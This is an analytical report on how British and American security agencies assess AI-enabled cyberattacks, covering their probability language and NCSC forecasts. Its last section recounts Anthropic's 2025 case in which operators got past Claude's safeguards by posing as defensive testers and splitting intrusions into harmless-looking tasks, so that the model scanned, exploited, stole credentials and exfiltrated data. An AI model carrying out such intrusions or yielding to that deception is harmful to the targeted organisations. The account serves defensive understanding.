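# How security agencies assess AI-enabled threats to companies and critical infrastructure

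## The agencies, their documents and the language of probability

Government security agencies assess how artificial intelligence (AI) changes the threat from foreign states and criminals, publish their assessments, and advise companies on protecting themselves. Their main concern is AI-enabled attacks, which are intrusions or deceptions in which AI does part of the work, whether or not people direct it. They write above all for operators of critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would disrupt essential services such as power, water, health care, finance and telecommunications. Since 2024 their publications have ranged from forecasts that give a probability for nearly every judgement to short alerts about attacks already under way. The weight a warning deserves depends a good deal on who issued it, the evidence behind it and what the agency means by a word like "likely".

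### Who issues the assessments

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, which intercepts foreign communications. Canada's Cyber Centre is likewise part of that country's signals-intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment. Being part of these agencies helps both centres learn what foreign hackers are planning, but it also means they can seldom publish their best evidence.

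In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian body in the Department of Homeland Security, defends the networks of federal civilian departments and helps infrastructure operators. It does not spy or make arrests, and it learns much of what it knows by helping victims. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reported that CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, which could mean a dozen attacks or several hundred. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is both a police force and a counter-intelligence service, and it learns of attacks from victims' complaints and its own investigations.

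Domestic security services, such as MI5 in Britain and ASIO in Australia, deal with spies, saboteurs and terrorists. They are relevant here mostly when the target is a person, such as an employee whom a foreign service approaches online under a false name. Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States form the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, and their agencies often sign documents together.

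All of the agencies address private firms because private firms own much of the infrastructure. In Britain, companies run the power grids, the telephone networks and, in England, the water supply. If an agency learns of a flaw in a water company's website, only the company can fix it. Agencies also learn from firms, since the first trace of a new attack method is often in a victim's records. Small firms matter too, because attackers can reach a large operator through a small supplier. Most of the advice is voluntary, so the agencies have to persuade, which gives them some reason to describe the danger in strong terms. Overstating a threat would also damage an agency's reputation much less than failing to warn of one before a blackout.

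### What they publish, and on what evidence

A strategic assessment covers the months or years ahead. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, is a typical example, with a few pages of judgements for firms and policymakers. Its analysts combined classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources, and the agency gives the same account of its sources in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, from November 2026. The agency does not reveal which judgement rests on which source, so an outsider cannot tell whether a conclusion came from an intercepted message or from published research.

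The office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets standards for British government analysts and asks them to distinguish judgements that rely on information from those that rely only on assumptions. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC openly flagged an assumption in a single judgement, with the words "assuming a lag, or no change to cyber security mitigations".

The authority of a joint statement comes from the agencies that sign it, and most of the underlying evidence stays in their files. In June 2026 the Five Eyes agencies warned that AI would transform both attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The line, quoted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), does not give a probability.

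Technical advisories and alerts deal with attacks that have already happened. An advisory explains how a tool or campaign works and how to detect it. The FBI issued one on 13 November 2026 for ARTEX, an automated attack tool. An alert comes out faster and often adds to an earlier advisory. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), an alert of 5 December, is based on victims' reports and the bureau's investigations. The FBI supplied technical traces that firms can look for in their own records, but warned firms to check them first, because an internet address that an attacker used in October may now belong to somebody harmless. As Skinner noted, it withheld the names of the victims and culprits. Such evidence is good for showing that something occurs but much weaker for showing how often, since nobody knows how many victims failed to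 notice or report an attack.

An agency head can be blunter in a speech than the analysts are in their reports. In November 2026, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, used a speech to warn of a possible unprecedented rise in cyber incidents within months. His evidence was public and easy to check. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But these flaws had been found and repaired, and Martin reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit them.

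### Why American documents say "Super Intelligence"

The FBI's December alert uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where a British document would use "artificial intelligence". The term comes from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September. Executive departments must now use it in correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the order, number 14434, does not change existing laws, regulations or contracts. An earlier White House order, number 14409, used the old term in its title, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

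The official reason for the rebrand is that current systems do far more than "artificial intelligence" originally suggested. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes Trump's shorter version, "It's not artificial, it's super."

The term is confusing because AI companies already used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. The order instead gives SI the existing legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems, including spam filters, that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, for objectives set by humans. So when the FBI writes that criminals used Super Intelligence, it is not claiming that they had anything more advanced than the AI in British or Canadian documents. Trump gave the presidential science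 adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). In early December Giella still found both terms on the websites of the State and Energy departments.

### How an intrusion unfolds

Most of the documents assume that the reader knows how an ordinary break-in proceeds. One example is a break-in at a water company with a customer website, an office network and a set of pumping stations.

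To find targets, the attackers first list everything the company exposes to the internet, such as the customer website, the staff login page and a neglected supplier portal, and look up who works there. In 2025 the NCSC judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI for this work.

Attackers next have to get in, either by tricking an employee into giving up a password or by using a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a system. Code that takes advantage of a vulnerability is called an exploit. When the software's maker learns of the flaw, it issues a fix, or patch. Until a fix exists, the flaw is called a zero-day, and even a careful company is exposed to it. After that, it is a known vulnerability, dangerous only to those who have not installed the patch. Many often have not, because installing a patch can mean stopping a service or breaking another program. Attackers also learn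 where to look when a flaw is disclosed. According to the NCSC, the time between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days by 2025.

The first account attackers capture usually has few privileges, so they try to gain more, ideally those of an administrator. They search for passwords left in files and for carelessly configured settings. According to the FBI, AI-enabled attacks rapidly chain several small misconfigurations together to gain administrative control. A security team that fixes the most severe flaws first might not reach any of these misconfigurations for months.

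Once the attackers have higher privileges, they move from machine to machine across the network. Defenders find this stage hard to detect because the attackers use real accounts, including those that belong to programs rather than people.

Finally, the attackers steal data or disrupt operations. Spies may copy files for months and do nothing else. Criminals may encrypt the billing system and demand a ransom. An attacker who wants to stop the water has to reach the operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and production lines. These computers are often old and hard to patch, since a patch may require a shutdown. The NCSC singled out the poorly secured ones as a concern.

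Defenders have a chance to notice an attack at each stage, and they have usually relied on human attackers needing time between stages. An attack can be AI-enabled at one stage or at all of them, and readers can infer little about the other stages from a forecast about one.

### What the probability words mean

The NCSC's forecasts use a fixed vocabulary called the probability yardstick, which ties seven phrases to ranges of probability. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the yardstick. Analysts use words because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* describes how Samuel Wilson, head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency in the 1970s, wondered why analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters did. American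 analysts now have their own scale, published in *Analytic Standards* (2015) by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

| British phrase | Range | US phrase | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
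| Likely or probable | about 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | about 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

The British ranges have gaps between them, and no British phrase covers exactly 50%. The American ranges meet, so "unlikely" can mean 45% in an American document, where the British term would be "realistic possibility".

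The NCSC's 2025 assessment uses three of these phrases in judgements about developments by 2027. It was "highly likely" that AI would help skilled attackers to find and use zero-days, which means a probability of at least 80%. There was a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences lagged. That phrase can sound dismissive or alarming, but it means slightly less probable than not. Fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely". Readers are most apt to find this phrase reassuring, but it means a chance of roughly 30%, which few companies would ignore if the risk were a serious fire.

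If a fully automated advanced attack takes place before the end of 2027, it will be compatible with the NCSC's forecast, because events with a 30% chance happen about three times in ten. The attack would still be evidence about which forecasters to trust. The NCSC would do much better than a forecaster who had put the chance at 3%, since its figure was ten times higher, but a forecaster who had said 90% would do three times better than the NCSC. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, and the yardstick includes neither.

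A fair test needs many forecasts. Out of twenty judgements at 85%, about seventeen should come true. If the judgements were independent, all twenty would come true only about 4% of the time, so an agency whose "highly likely" judgements always come true has probably set its probabilities too low. Judgements about AI are not independent, though, because they all depend on how fast the technology improves. If it improves faster than the analysts expected, several will fail at once. Vague wording also makes forecasts hard to check. ODNI asks American analysts to specify the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, partly so that someone can check the judgement afterwards. The NCSC gave a date for its "unlikely" judgement but did not define an "advanced" attack, so people could disagree about whether the judgement was right.

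Probability is also different from confidence, which is how solid the basis for an estimate is. Two analysts may both put an event at 30%, one from ten years of incident records and the other from three weeks with a new AI model. The second estimate is far more likely to change. American rules forbid analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University recorded that senior readers were confused when assessments did so. British analysts also separate the two. They rate their confidence high, moderate or low after considering the information they had, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. But the NCSC's public assessment of 2025 has no confidence ratings, so readers were not told how firm its probabilities were, even though the NCSC expected technical surprise in the field.

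The American standards do not cover purely law-enforcement information, so an FBI alert that draws on criminal investigations need not follow the scale. The word "likely" in such an alert may have only its ordinary meaning.

The British probability terms are also easily lost in press releases and news reports. The NCSC's November 2026 press release, *Cyber chief*, had the heading "UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", with no probability word. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) used "will face" in the headline and "likely to face" in the summary. On the yardstick, "likely" leaves at least a one-in-four chance that the attacks do not happen.

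## Three British forecasts: 2024, 2025 and 2026

The NCSC has forecast the effect of AI on cyber intrusion three times. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, covered the next two years. The May 2025 assessment covered the period to 2027, and the November 2026 assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers the period to 2028. The agency's annual review, *The State of the Cyber Nation*, released on 3 November 2026, also contains forecasts for 2028.

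The May 2025 assessment seems to have been classified originally. Tech Monitor quoted Pat McFadden, the minister who presented it at the NCSC's CYBERUK conference, as saying that the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment".

The table compares the main judgements. The 2026 column comes from the annual review, except for the entry on known vulnerabilities, which comes from the government's answer to a parliamentary question in July.

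| Subject | January 2024 | May 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall effect of AI | Almost certain to increase the volume and impact of attacks | Almost certain to increase the frequency and intensity of threats | Highly likely to increase the scale and efficiency of hostile operations |
| Ransomware | Likely to add to the global threat | Highly likely that criminals will use AI more | Highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in an attack on critical infrastructure |
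| Known vulnerabilities | Highly likely to make it harder to patch in time | Almost certain to make attackers better at exploiting them | Highly likely that attackers will use AI on those in old infrastructure technology |
| New flaws | Likely to help with research, but highly likely to help only capable attackers | Highly likely to help skilled attackers find and use zero-days | More likely to scale up existing techniques than to find new flaws |
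| Critical infrastructure | No separate judgement | Realistic possibility that critical systems become more vulnerable, if defences lag | Highly likely that China intends to use AI against it |
| Defended and undefended organisations | No separate judgement | Almost certain that a divide will open | Defenders keep a "structural advantage" if they invest |
| Human operators | More advanced uses of AI unlikely before 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks unlikely | Almost certain that AI will be a "force multiplier" |

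The overall judgement went from "almost certain" to "highly likely", but the rest of its wording also changed, so the analysts may not have become less sure. The change of subject is clearer, since the 2024 assessment did not mention critical infrastructure and by 2026 it was in the headline.

### From phishing to software flaws

In 2024 the NCSC expected AI to help attackers mainly with social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away access or information. Language models could already write convincing phishing emails without the spelling and translation mistakes that often reveal them. The NCSC also thought attackers would use AI to identify which stolen files were valuable, which would make each theft more damaging.

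The assessment expected much less uplift for malware, exploits and movement inside a network, which would continue to depend on human expertise. It graded the uplift for each stage of an attack and each type of attacker, on a scale that rises from "minimal" through "moderate" and plain "uplift" to "significant".

| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Novice criminals, hackers for hire, hacktivists |
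|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Social engineering and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Moving through the network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

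The low grades for malware reflected the analysts' view that AI could produce malware able to evade current filters only if someone trained it on good examples of exploits. They saw a "realistic possibility" that the most capable states had large enough collections, and thought almost nobody else would. This argument has since weakened, because general-purpose models turned out to be good at working with code, and attackers can rent or download them. The NCSC had allowed for a "realistic possibility" that data and expertise would matter less as better models spread, and it stated that the whole assessment assumed no breakthrough in transformative AI.

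By May 2025 the NCSC had shifted its emphasis to software. It judged that the most significant development would "highly likely" come from using AI to search for flaws in code or configuration and to write exploits for them. Its stated reason was that such flaws give access to systems.

A flaw in widely used software exposes every organisation that runs it, whereas a phishing attacker has to fool each person separately. Developing exploits also suits AI because an exploit either works or fails on a test copy of the program. A model can therefore make thousands of attempts without a person judging each one.

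For example, in late October 2026 governments and companies hurried to update a programming language that about 70% of websites depend on. According to ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026), researchers had used AI to discover two critical flaws in it. In theory, either flaw could have let an intruder take control of a web server without a password, and could have exposed more organisations at once than any phishing campaign could reach.

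### Why attackers exploit known flaws sooner

When a vendor releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw it fixes. They then work out how to trigger the flaw, write an exploit and scan the internet for machines that still run the old version. The 2024 assessment stressed the scanning, and judged it "highly likely" that AI would make the search for vulnerable devices quicker and more precise. By 2025 the gap between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC was "almost certain" that AI would shorten it further.

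AI can speed up all of the attacker's steps, but the defender's are harder to shorten because installing a patch still disrupts the business. Suppose a company takes 14 days to install a patch and attackers take 10 days to produce an exploit, so the company is exposed for 4 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days and the company still takes 14, it is exposed for 12 days, three times as long.

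The NCSC thought it "highly likely" that AI would raise the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques rather than creating new ones. It also expected faster exploitation to increase the threat to critical infrastructure and its suppliers.

AI also increases the number of patches. The thousand-odd Linux fixes that Horne mentioned in his November 2026 speech come to more than thirty a day. Most will not matter to a given company, but somebody has to work out which ones do. The IT Nerd (2026), in *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028*, reported a warning in the annual review that attackers who use AI to find flaws could exploit them before organisations deploy the patches.

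### Weaker attackers and weaker defenders

The NCSC has consistently expected AI to help beginners, though from a low starting point. In 2024 it was "almost certain" that less skilled attackers would gain significantly in simple operations such as targeted phishing, and that capable criminal groups would sell AI tools to anyone willing to pay.

In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC said skilled criminals would "highly likely" concentrate on getting around the safeguards of AI models and of commercial penetration-testing tools, which firms use to test their own networks for weak points. The criminals would then rent out the resulting tools as a service. The NCSC judged it "highly likely" that such tools would enable more states and non-state groups to carry out AI-enabled intrusions. It expected novices to use them for opportunistic snooping and disruption, and only highly capable states to get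 the full benefit of AI in advanced operations in the near term.

For defenders, the 2025 assessment forecast a "digital divide". It judged that there was only a "remote chance" that everyone would have AI for cyber defence by 2027, so it was "almost certain" that some systems would keep pace with the threat while a large proportion fell behind. *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (Mercer, 2026) reports that Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at Surrey University, made a similar point in November 2026. He thought advanced AI could help defenders find and fix flaws, but warned that if they lacked access to it, "the bad guys will beat them to it."

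The 2026 review was more hopeful. Martin quoted its statement that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own or operate the systems, can monitor and change them, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. The British government has used this advantage with some success. A four-week trial of AI on its own networks grew into a longer project and found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical.

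The review added that the advantage "is not a given", and for many firms this caveat matters more than the advantage itself. An attacker has to discover how a network is laid out, while its owner should already know. But many owners have no complete list of their equipment, and some run machines that nobody can update, so they have very little ability to use the advantage, unlike a bank with a large security team.

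### What the NCSC expects by 2028

The best-known forecast of November 2026 is that AI-powered malware will "highly likely" feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. A single attack would fulfil it. Critical infrastructure includes hospitals, which criminals have held to ransom for years, and in 2025 the NCSC was already "almost certain" that attackers used AI to write basic malware. If "AI-powered" covers any malware that a model helped to write, the forecast may already have come true without anyone noticing, because victims usually cannot tell how the malware was written. If it covers only malware that queries a model while it runs, the forecast is a much stronger claim.

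The deadline is also unclear. Most reports give it as "by 2028", Mercer gives it as "before 2028", and the NCSC forecast attacks "within two years" in its press release. Depending on the reading, the forecast period is anywhere from about 14 to 26 months.

Mercer pointed out that the NCSC had made a separate forecast about attackers using AI against known weaknesses in old infrastructure technology. The parliamentary answer of 8 July 2026 gave the probability as "highly likely" by 2028. Three weeks earlier, Horne had discussed the same subject in a lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, and RUSI's summary, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, gave the probability as "likely". On the yardstick, "likely" means at least 55% and "highly likely" at least 80%. The NCSC may have raised its estimate in between, but it seems more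 plausible that the summary omitted "highly". In 2025, Tech Monitor had similarly written that AI would "likely" help attackers to exploit known vulnerabilities, which the NCSC had called "almost certain".

The other 2028 judgements concern states. According to The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026), the NCSC thought it "highly likely" that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations for geopolitical ends. It named China as the state best placed to use AI against British critical infrastructure, and judged it "highly likely" that China had the intent to do so. In 2024 the agency had said only that highly capable states were "almost certainly" best placed to exploit AI, without naming any. The judgements about China's intent and ability are not a forecast that it will attack. The Straits Times' *UK must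 expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) noted that Beijing, Moscow and Tehran have repeatedly denied such accusations.

These judgements imply that AI's effects will remain uneven, with some states much better placed than others. The review called it "almost certain" that AI would be a force multiplier, which suggests that AI will help human attackers achieve more rather than replace them.

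### State attacks and "tech on the cheap"

Horne said in a RUSI lecture in June 2026 that the NCSC had handled about 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it, and had linked three-quarters of them to hostile states.

Computer Weekly reported that the 200 incidents occurred between January and May 2026, while Mercer, citing an NCSC release of 17 June, placed them in the twelve months to May. The longer period is more plausible because 200 incidents in five months would be a rate of 480 a year, and the NCSC gave support in only 337 incidents of all kinds in the year to August 2026.

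The three-quarters figure covers incidents that the NCSC dealt with. The NCSC is part of an intelligence agency, so it probably sees a higher proportion of espionage than an ordinary company does. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*, Horne said in April 2026 that ransomware was still the most common threat to most firms, although states were behind most nationally significant incidents. The June figures also do not show how many of the attackers used AI.

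States have shown that they are willing to attack essential services. Britain and the EU blamed a unit of Russia's FSB security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025. If the attack had succeeded, 500,000 people could have lost power in winter.

In November Horne argued that organisations had got away with "doing tech on the cheap" for decades by keeping systems in use after their makers stopped supporting them and by delaying upgrades to save money. These practices left weaknesses that AI lets attackers find and exploit on a much larger scale, so the gamble is no longer a good one. Horne warned executives that they would have to explain themselves to investors, customers and staff when food was missing from the shelves or the power went out.

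The example of empty shelves came from a recent attack, in October 2026, in which hackers turned up the temperature in French supermarkets' refrigerators and the food thawed. The refrigeration systems used old technology that no longer received updates, and they were connected directly to the internet with default passwords. British fridges were affected too, and ABC News reported that NCSC staff worked through the night to contact organisations that had the vulnerable equipment. Horne said this was not an AI attack, so although it supports the argument about cheap technology well, it is not evidence about AI.

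The wider figures also point to old weaknesses. The Next Web reported that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with an attack on an internet-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or exploitation of a remote-access service. Even state-backed hackers often used flaws that already had a patch. O'Flaherty (2026), in *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, cited experts who agreed that businesses would find it harder to get away with longstanding weaknesses.

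This gives boards a stronger reason to spend, because the money is well spent even if the AI forecasts turn out to be wrong. In November the NCSC accordingly gave firms basic advice, which was to keep devices up to date, limit administrator access and back up important data. Attacks can be expensive. Jaguar Land Rover, a carmaker, put the direct cost of the attack it suffered in 2025 at about £196 million, and its suppliers lost money as well.

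Horne's argument is less fair to firms that bought insecure products in good faith. A supermarket cannot write a patch for a refrigerator, so it can only disconnect or replace it. In 2025, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had put more of the responsibility on suppliers. Martin recalled him saying that the industry knew how to build secure products but the commercial incentives to do so were too weak. If so, customers who spend more on technology will not necessarily get safer technology.

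### How the 2025 forecast has held up

The 2025 assessment runs to 2027, so any verdict in December 2026 is provisional, but several of its judgements have come true. The NCSC was "almost certain" that skilled attackers would keep experimenting with automating parts of an attack, and they did. An NCSC annual review, apparently that of 2025, reported fully automated phishing campaigns against chosen targets and the automation of other stages, according to a summary by Alston Privacy. AI attack tools have also spread to more users, as the NCSC thought "highly likely". Both states and criminals now use ARTEX, the tool that the FBI described in November 2026. Attackers have mostly kept to familiar methods, judging by the 88% figure, although that figure comes from the agency that made the forecast.

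These successes deserve only modest credit. Five of the six key judgements at the front of the 2025 assessment contain the words "almost certainly", and most of them describe trends that had already begun. One is that insufficient security will almost certainly give attackers more opportunity, which is close to true by definition.

The NCSC's more important judgement, that flaw-finding would be the most significant development, looks half right so far. AI has plainly transformed the search for flaws. But the NCSC was forecasting a threat, and in November 2026 experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Attackers may be a few months behind, as Horne's warning about the coming months implies, or defenders may be making better use of the same tools. The figures for 2027 should help show which explanation is right.

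Other judgements are too vague to test. The NCSC was "almost certain" that AI would increase the frequency and intensity of cyber threats, but did not say how to measure either. It does count nationally significant incidents, but its figures are hard to reconcile with its public statements. The 2025 review counted 204, more than double the previous year's number (Cueto, 2025, *UK faces four major cyberattacks weekly*), and the 2026 review counted 80. Yet Horne said in April 2026 that the number of incidents was "fairly steady". At the earlier rate, there would have been more than 80 by the end of January. The agency may have changed how it classifies incidents, or Horne may have had a different total in mind. In either case, the counts cannot be used to measure AI's effect.

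The "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable is even harder to check. It applied only if defences lagged or stayed the same, and nobody can observe vulnerability directly. If 2027 passes without a known attack on these systems, the NCSC could reasonably say that defences had improved, that the systems were vulnerable but nobody attacked them, or that an event with a probability below 50% did not occur. The forecast of a digital divide is also hard to check, because some organisations were better defended than others long before AI, and the NCSC did not specify how large the gap would be.

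Some judgements look too cautious about how much AI can do by itself. The 2024 assessment predicted that AI would give even the most capable states only "minimal uplift" in moving through a network. Within the two years it covered, the AI company Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which a model did most of the work, including moving through networks, while people made the main decisions.

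The best-known line of the 2025 assessment was that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely" in the period to 2027. It was not among the key judgements on the first page. The NCSC added, without a probability word, that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop". This was literally true of the campaign that Anthropic reported, in which people chose the targets and approved important steps. But within six months of the forecast, people's share of the work was already small, and ARTEX has since made automation available to many more attackers.

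Whether the forecast fails may depend on how one reads "fully automated" and "advanced". A strict reading could require that no person touch the operation after launch and that the target be well defended. The distinction hardly matters to a company under attack, because an intruder who pauses only for a person to approve the next step leaves almost as little time to respond as one who never pauses. With a year of the forecast period left, a probability of roughly 30% looks too low.

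The NCSC's tone has changed. In a December 2026 blog post for the agency, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Peter Haigh argued that progress in frontier AI, the most capable general models of the day, had changed the risk for all organisations.

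## The AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025

Six months after the NCSC judged fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely", Anthropic announced that hackers had used its AI model, Claude, to do most of the work in an espionage campaign. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The main source on the case is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got into "a handful" of them, which Anthropic did not name.

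Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts it had identified, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified under oath at a congressional hearing on 17 December that the company had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed hostile act (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, hearing transcript, 2026).

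Hackers had misused Claude before. The New York Times' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Anthropic said Chinese hackers had used its AI against telecommunications providers and government databases in Vietnam. In other intrusions that Anthropic described that summer, people had directed the model throughout. This time, by the company's estimate, Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions for each target.

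### How the campaign ran

The attackers built software that connected Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs, to ordinary security tools. Most of these were open-source tools that firms use to test their own networks. The software broke each intrusion into small tasks, passed them to separate copies of Claude, tracked the results and selected the next request. Each task looked legitimate on its own. To get past Claude's safety training, the operators also posed as employees of cybersecurity firms running defensive tests. They spread the work over many accounts and hid where their traffic came from.

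People chose the targets. Claude then surveyed several of them at once, listing each one's exposed systems, login methods and possible flaws. In one of the successful break-ins, it then mapped the internal network and identified the databases and other valuable systems.

To break into a network, Claude searched for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested the code. In an example Anthropic gave, getting from the first scan to a foothold inside the network took one to four hours of work by Claude and two to ten minutes by a person, who read Claude's findings and approved the attack.

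Once inside, Claude collected passwords and other credentials, tried them on one system after another and worked out which systems each credential opened. People reviewed the credentials and decided whether Claude could use them on particularly sensitive systems.

Claude worked most independently when stealing data. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude spent two to six hours copying account details, creating a hidden account for later use and sorting the material by its value to an intelligence service. A person then took five to twenty minutes to approve what the group would take. Claude also kept written records throughout, so that operators could resume after an interruption or hand the work over to colleagues. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

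The model frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, producing passwords that did not work and "discoveries" that were already public. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Mistakes can also expose an intruder, because security teams look for signs such as bursts of failed logins. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an NCSC finding from March 2026 that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

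### Why outsiders depended on Anthropic

The campaign gave the agencies a public example of a model carrying out nearly every stage of a real intrusion, which until then they had mostly forecast. But most of the evidence came from Anthropic, whose product the attackers had misused.

Anthropic was in some ways in the best position to describe the campaign, because it had the requests that the attackers sent to Claude and Claude's answers. A victim's records may show a scan, a login and a copied file, but they seldom show whether a person or a model was responsible.

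Anthropic's view was also limited to what passed through Claude, as it acknowledged. If the operators also used another company's model or did part of the work by hand, Anthropic would probably not have known. Its estimate that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort is therefore partly an estimate of work it could not observe.

Official documents about the case can appear to confirm Anthropic's account when they only repeat it. On 26 November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and treated the campaign as established fact. Eleven of the letter's twelve footnotes cite Anthropic's report, and the other cites a newspaper article about it.

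### What the sceptics doubted

Many security specialists complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other organisations would need to check whether GTG-1002 had attacked them too. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* pointed out that CISA and partner agencies had recently published detailed indicators for Chinese state espionage. A security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

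Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Anthropic had collected indicators and taken steps to share them with partners, including other leading AI companies. This partly answers the complaint, because those AI companies could look for the same customers and Anthropic had notified the victims it knew about. But a chemical manufacturer that Anthropic had not identified as a victim still had no indicators to search for, and independent researchers had none to verify.

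The 80–90% figure is harder to defend, because Anthropic described it in several ways. In the full report it is a share of tactical work, but in Anthropic's summary for general readers it is a share of the whole campaign. Graham testified that it referred to tasks, with people reviewing and directing in the remaining 10–20%. It does not seem to be a share of time, since people account for between 1% and 14% of the hours in the two worked examples, depending on which ends of the ranges one takes. A count of tasks also depends on how finely one divides them. If the attackers' software splits one scan into fifty requests, the model's share goes up although its responsibility stays the same. The figure also seems to leave out the people who designed the software.

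Anthropic also inferred the model's independence from its speed. In its summary, the company originally gave the peak as thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. Nobody types that fast, so the attackers must have automated the work. But scanning programs without AI can be much faster, so speed is weak evidence of how many decisions the model made. The examples of what Claude did between approvals are better evidence, though outsiders have only Anthropic's description of them.

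Some researchers doubted that AI agents could do such things at all, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. Test results have since weakened this objection. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in NCSC tests, the best public models went in eighteen months from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, at about £65 per attempt. In British and American government tests in July 2026, the strongest models got through a simulated corporate network in six or seven out of ten attempts. The same task would take a human expert about twenty hours. The models of September 2025 were weaker, and a simulation is easier than a well-defended company, but GTG-1002 had people to check the results and approve the important steps.

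The same article cites the low success rate as a reason for doubt. If "a handful" means five, the group got into about one target in six. A spy agency may still consider one government ministry worth thirty attempts. Nobody has published the success rate of human hackers against the same targets, so there is no way to tell whether Claude did worse.

Finally, Anthropic stood to gain commercially and politically from the report. Daniel Card, a security researcher quoted in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, called the affair "a marketing stunt". Reporting that its model could do the work of skilled hackers made the model look very capable, and Anthropic recommended AI, including its own, for defence. Woodward and Rogoyski argue more generally that AI developers, under pressure to raise enormous sums, mix product releases with alarming announcements about what their models can do. At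 the hearing, Graham argued for restricting exports of advanced chips to China on the grounds that Chinese hackers who have to use American models can be caught.

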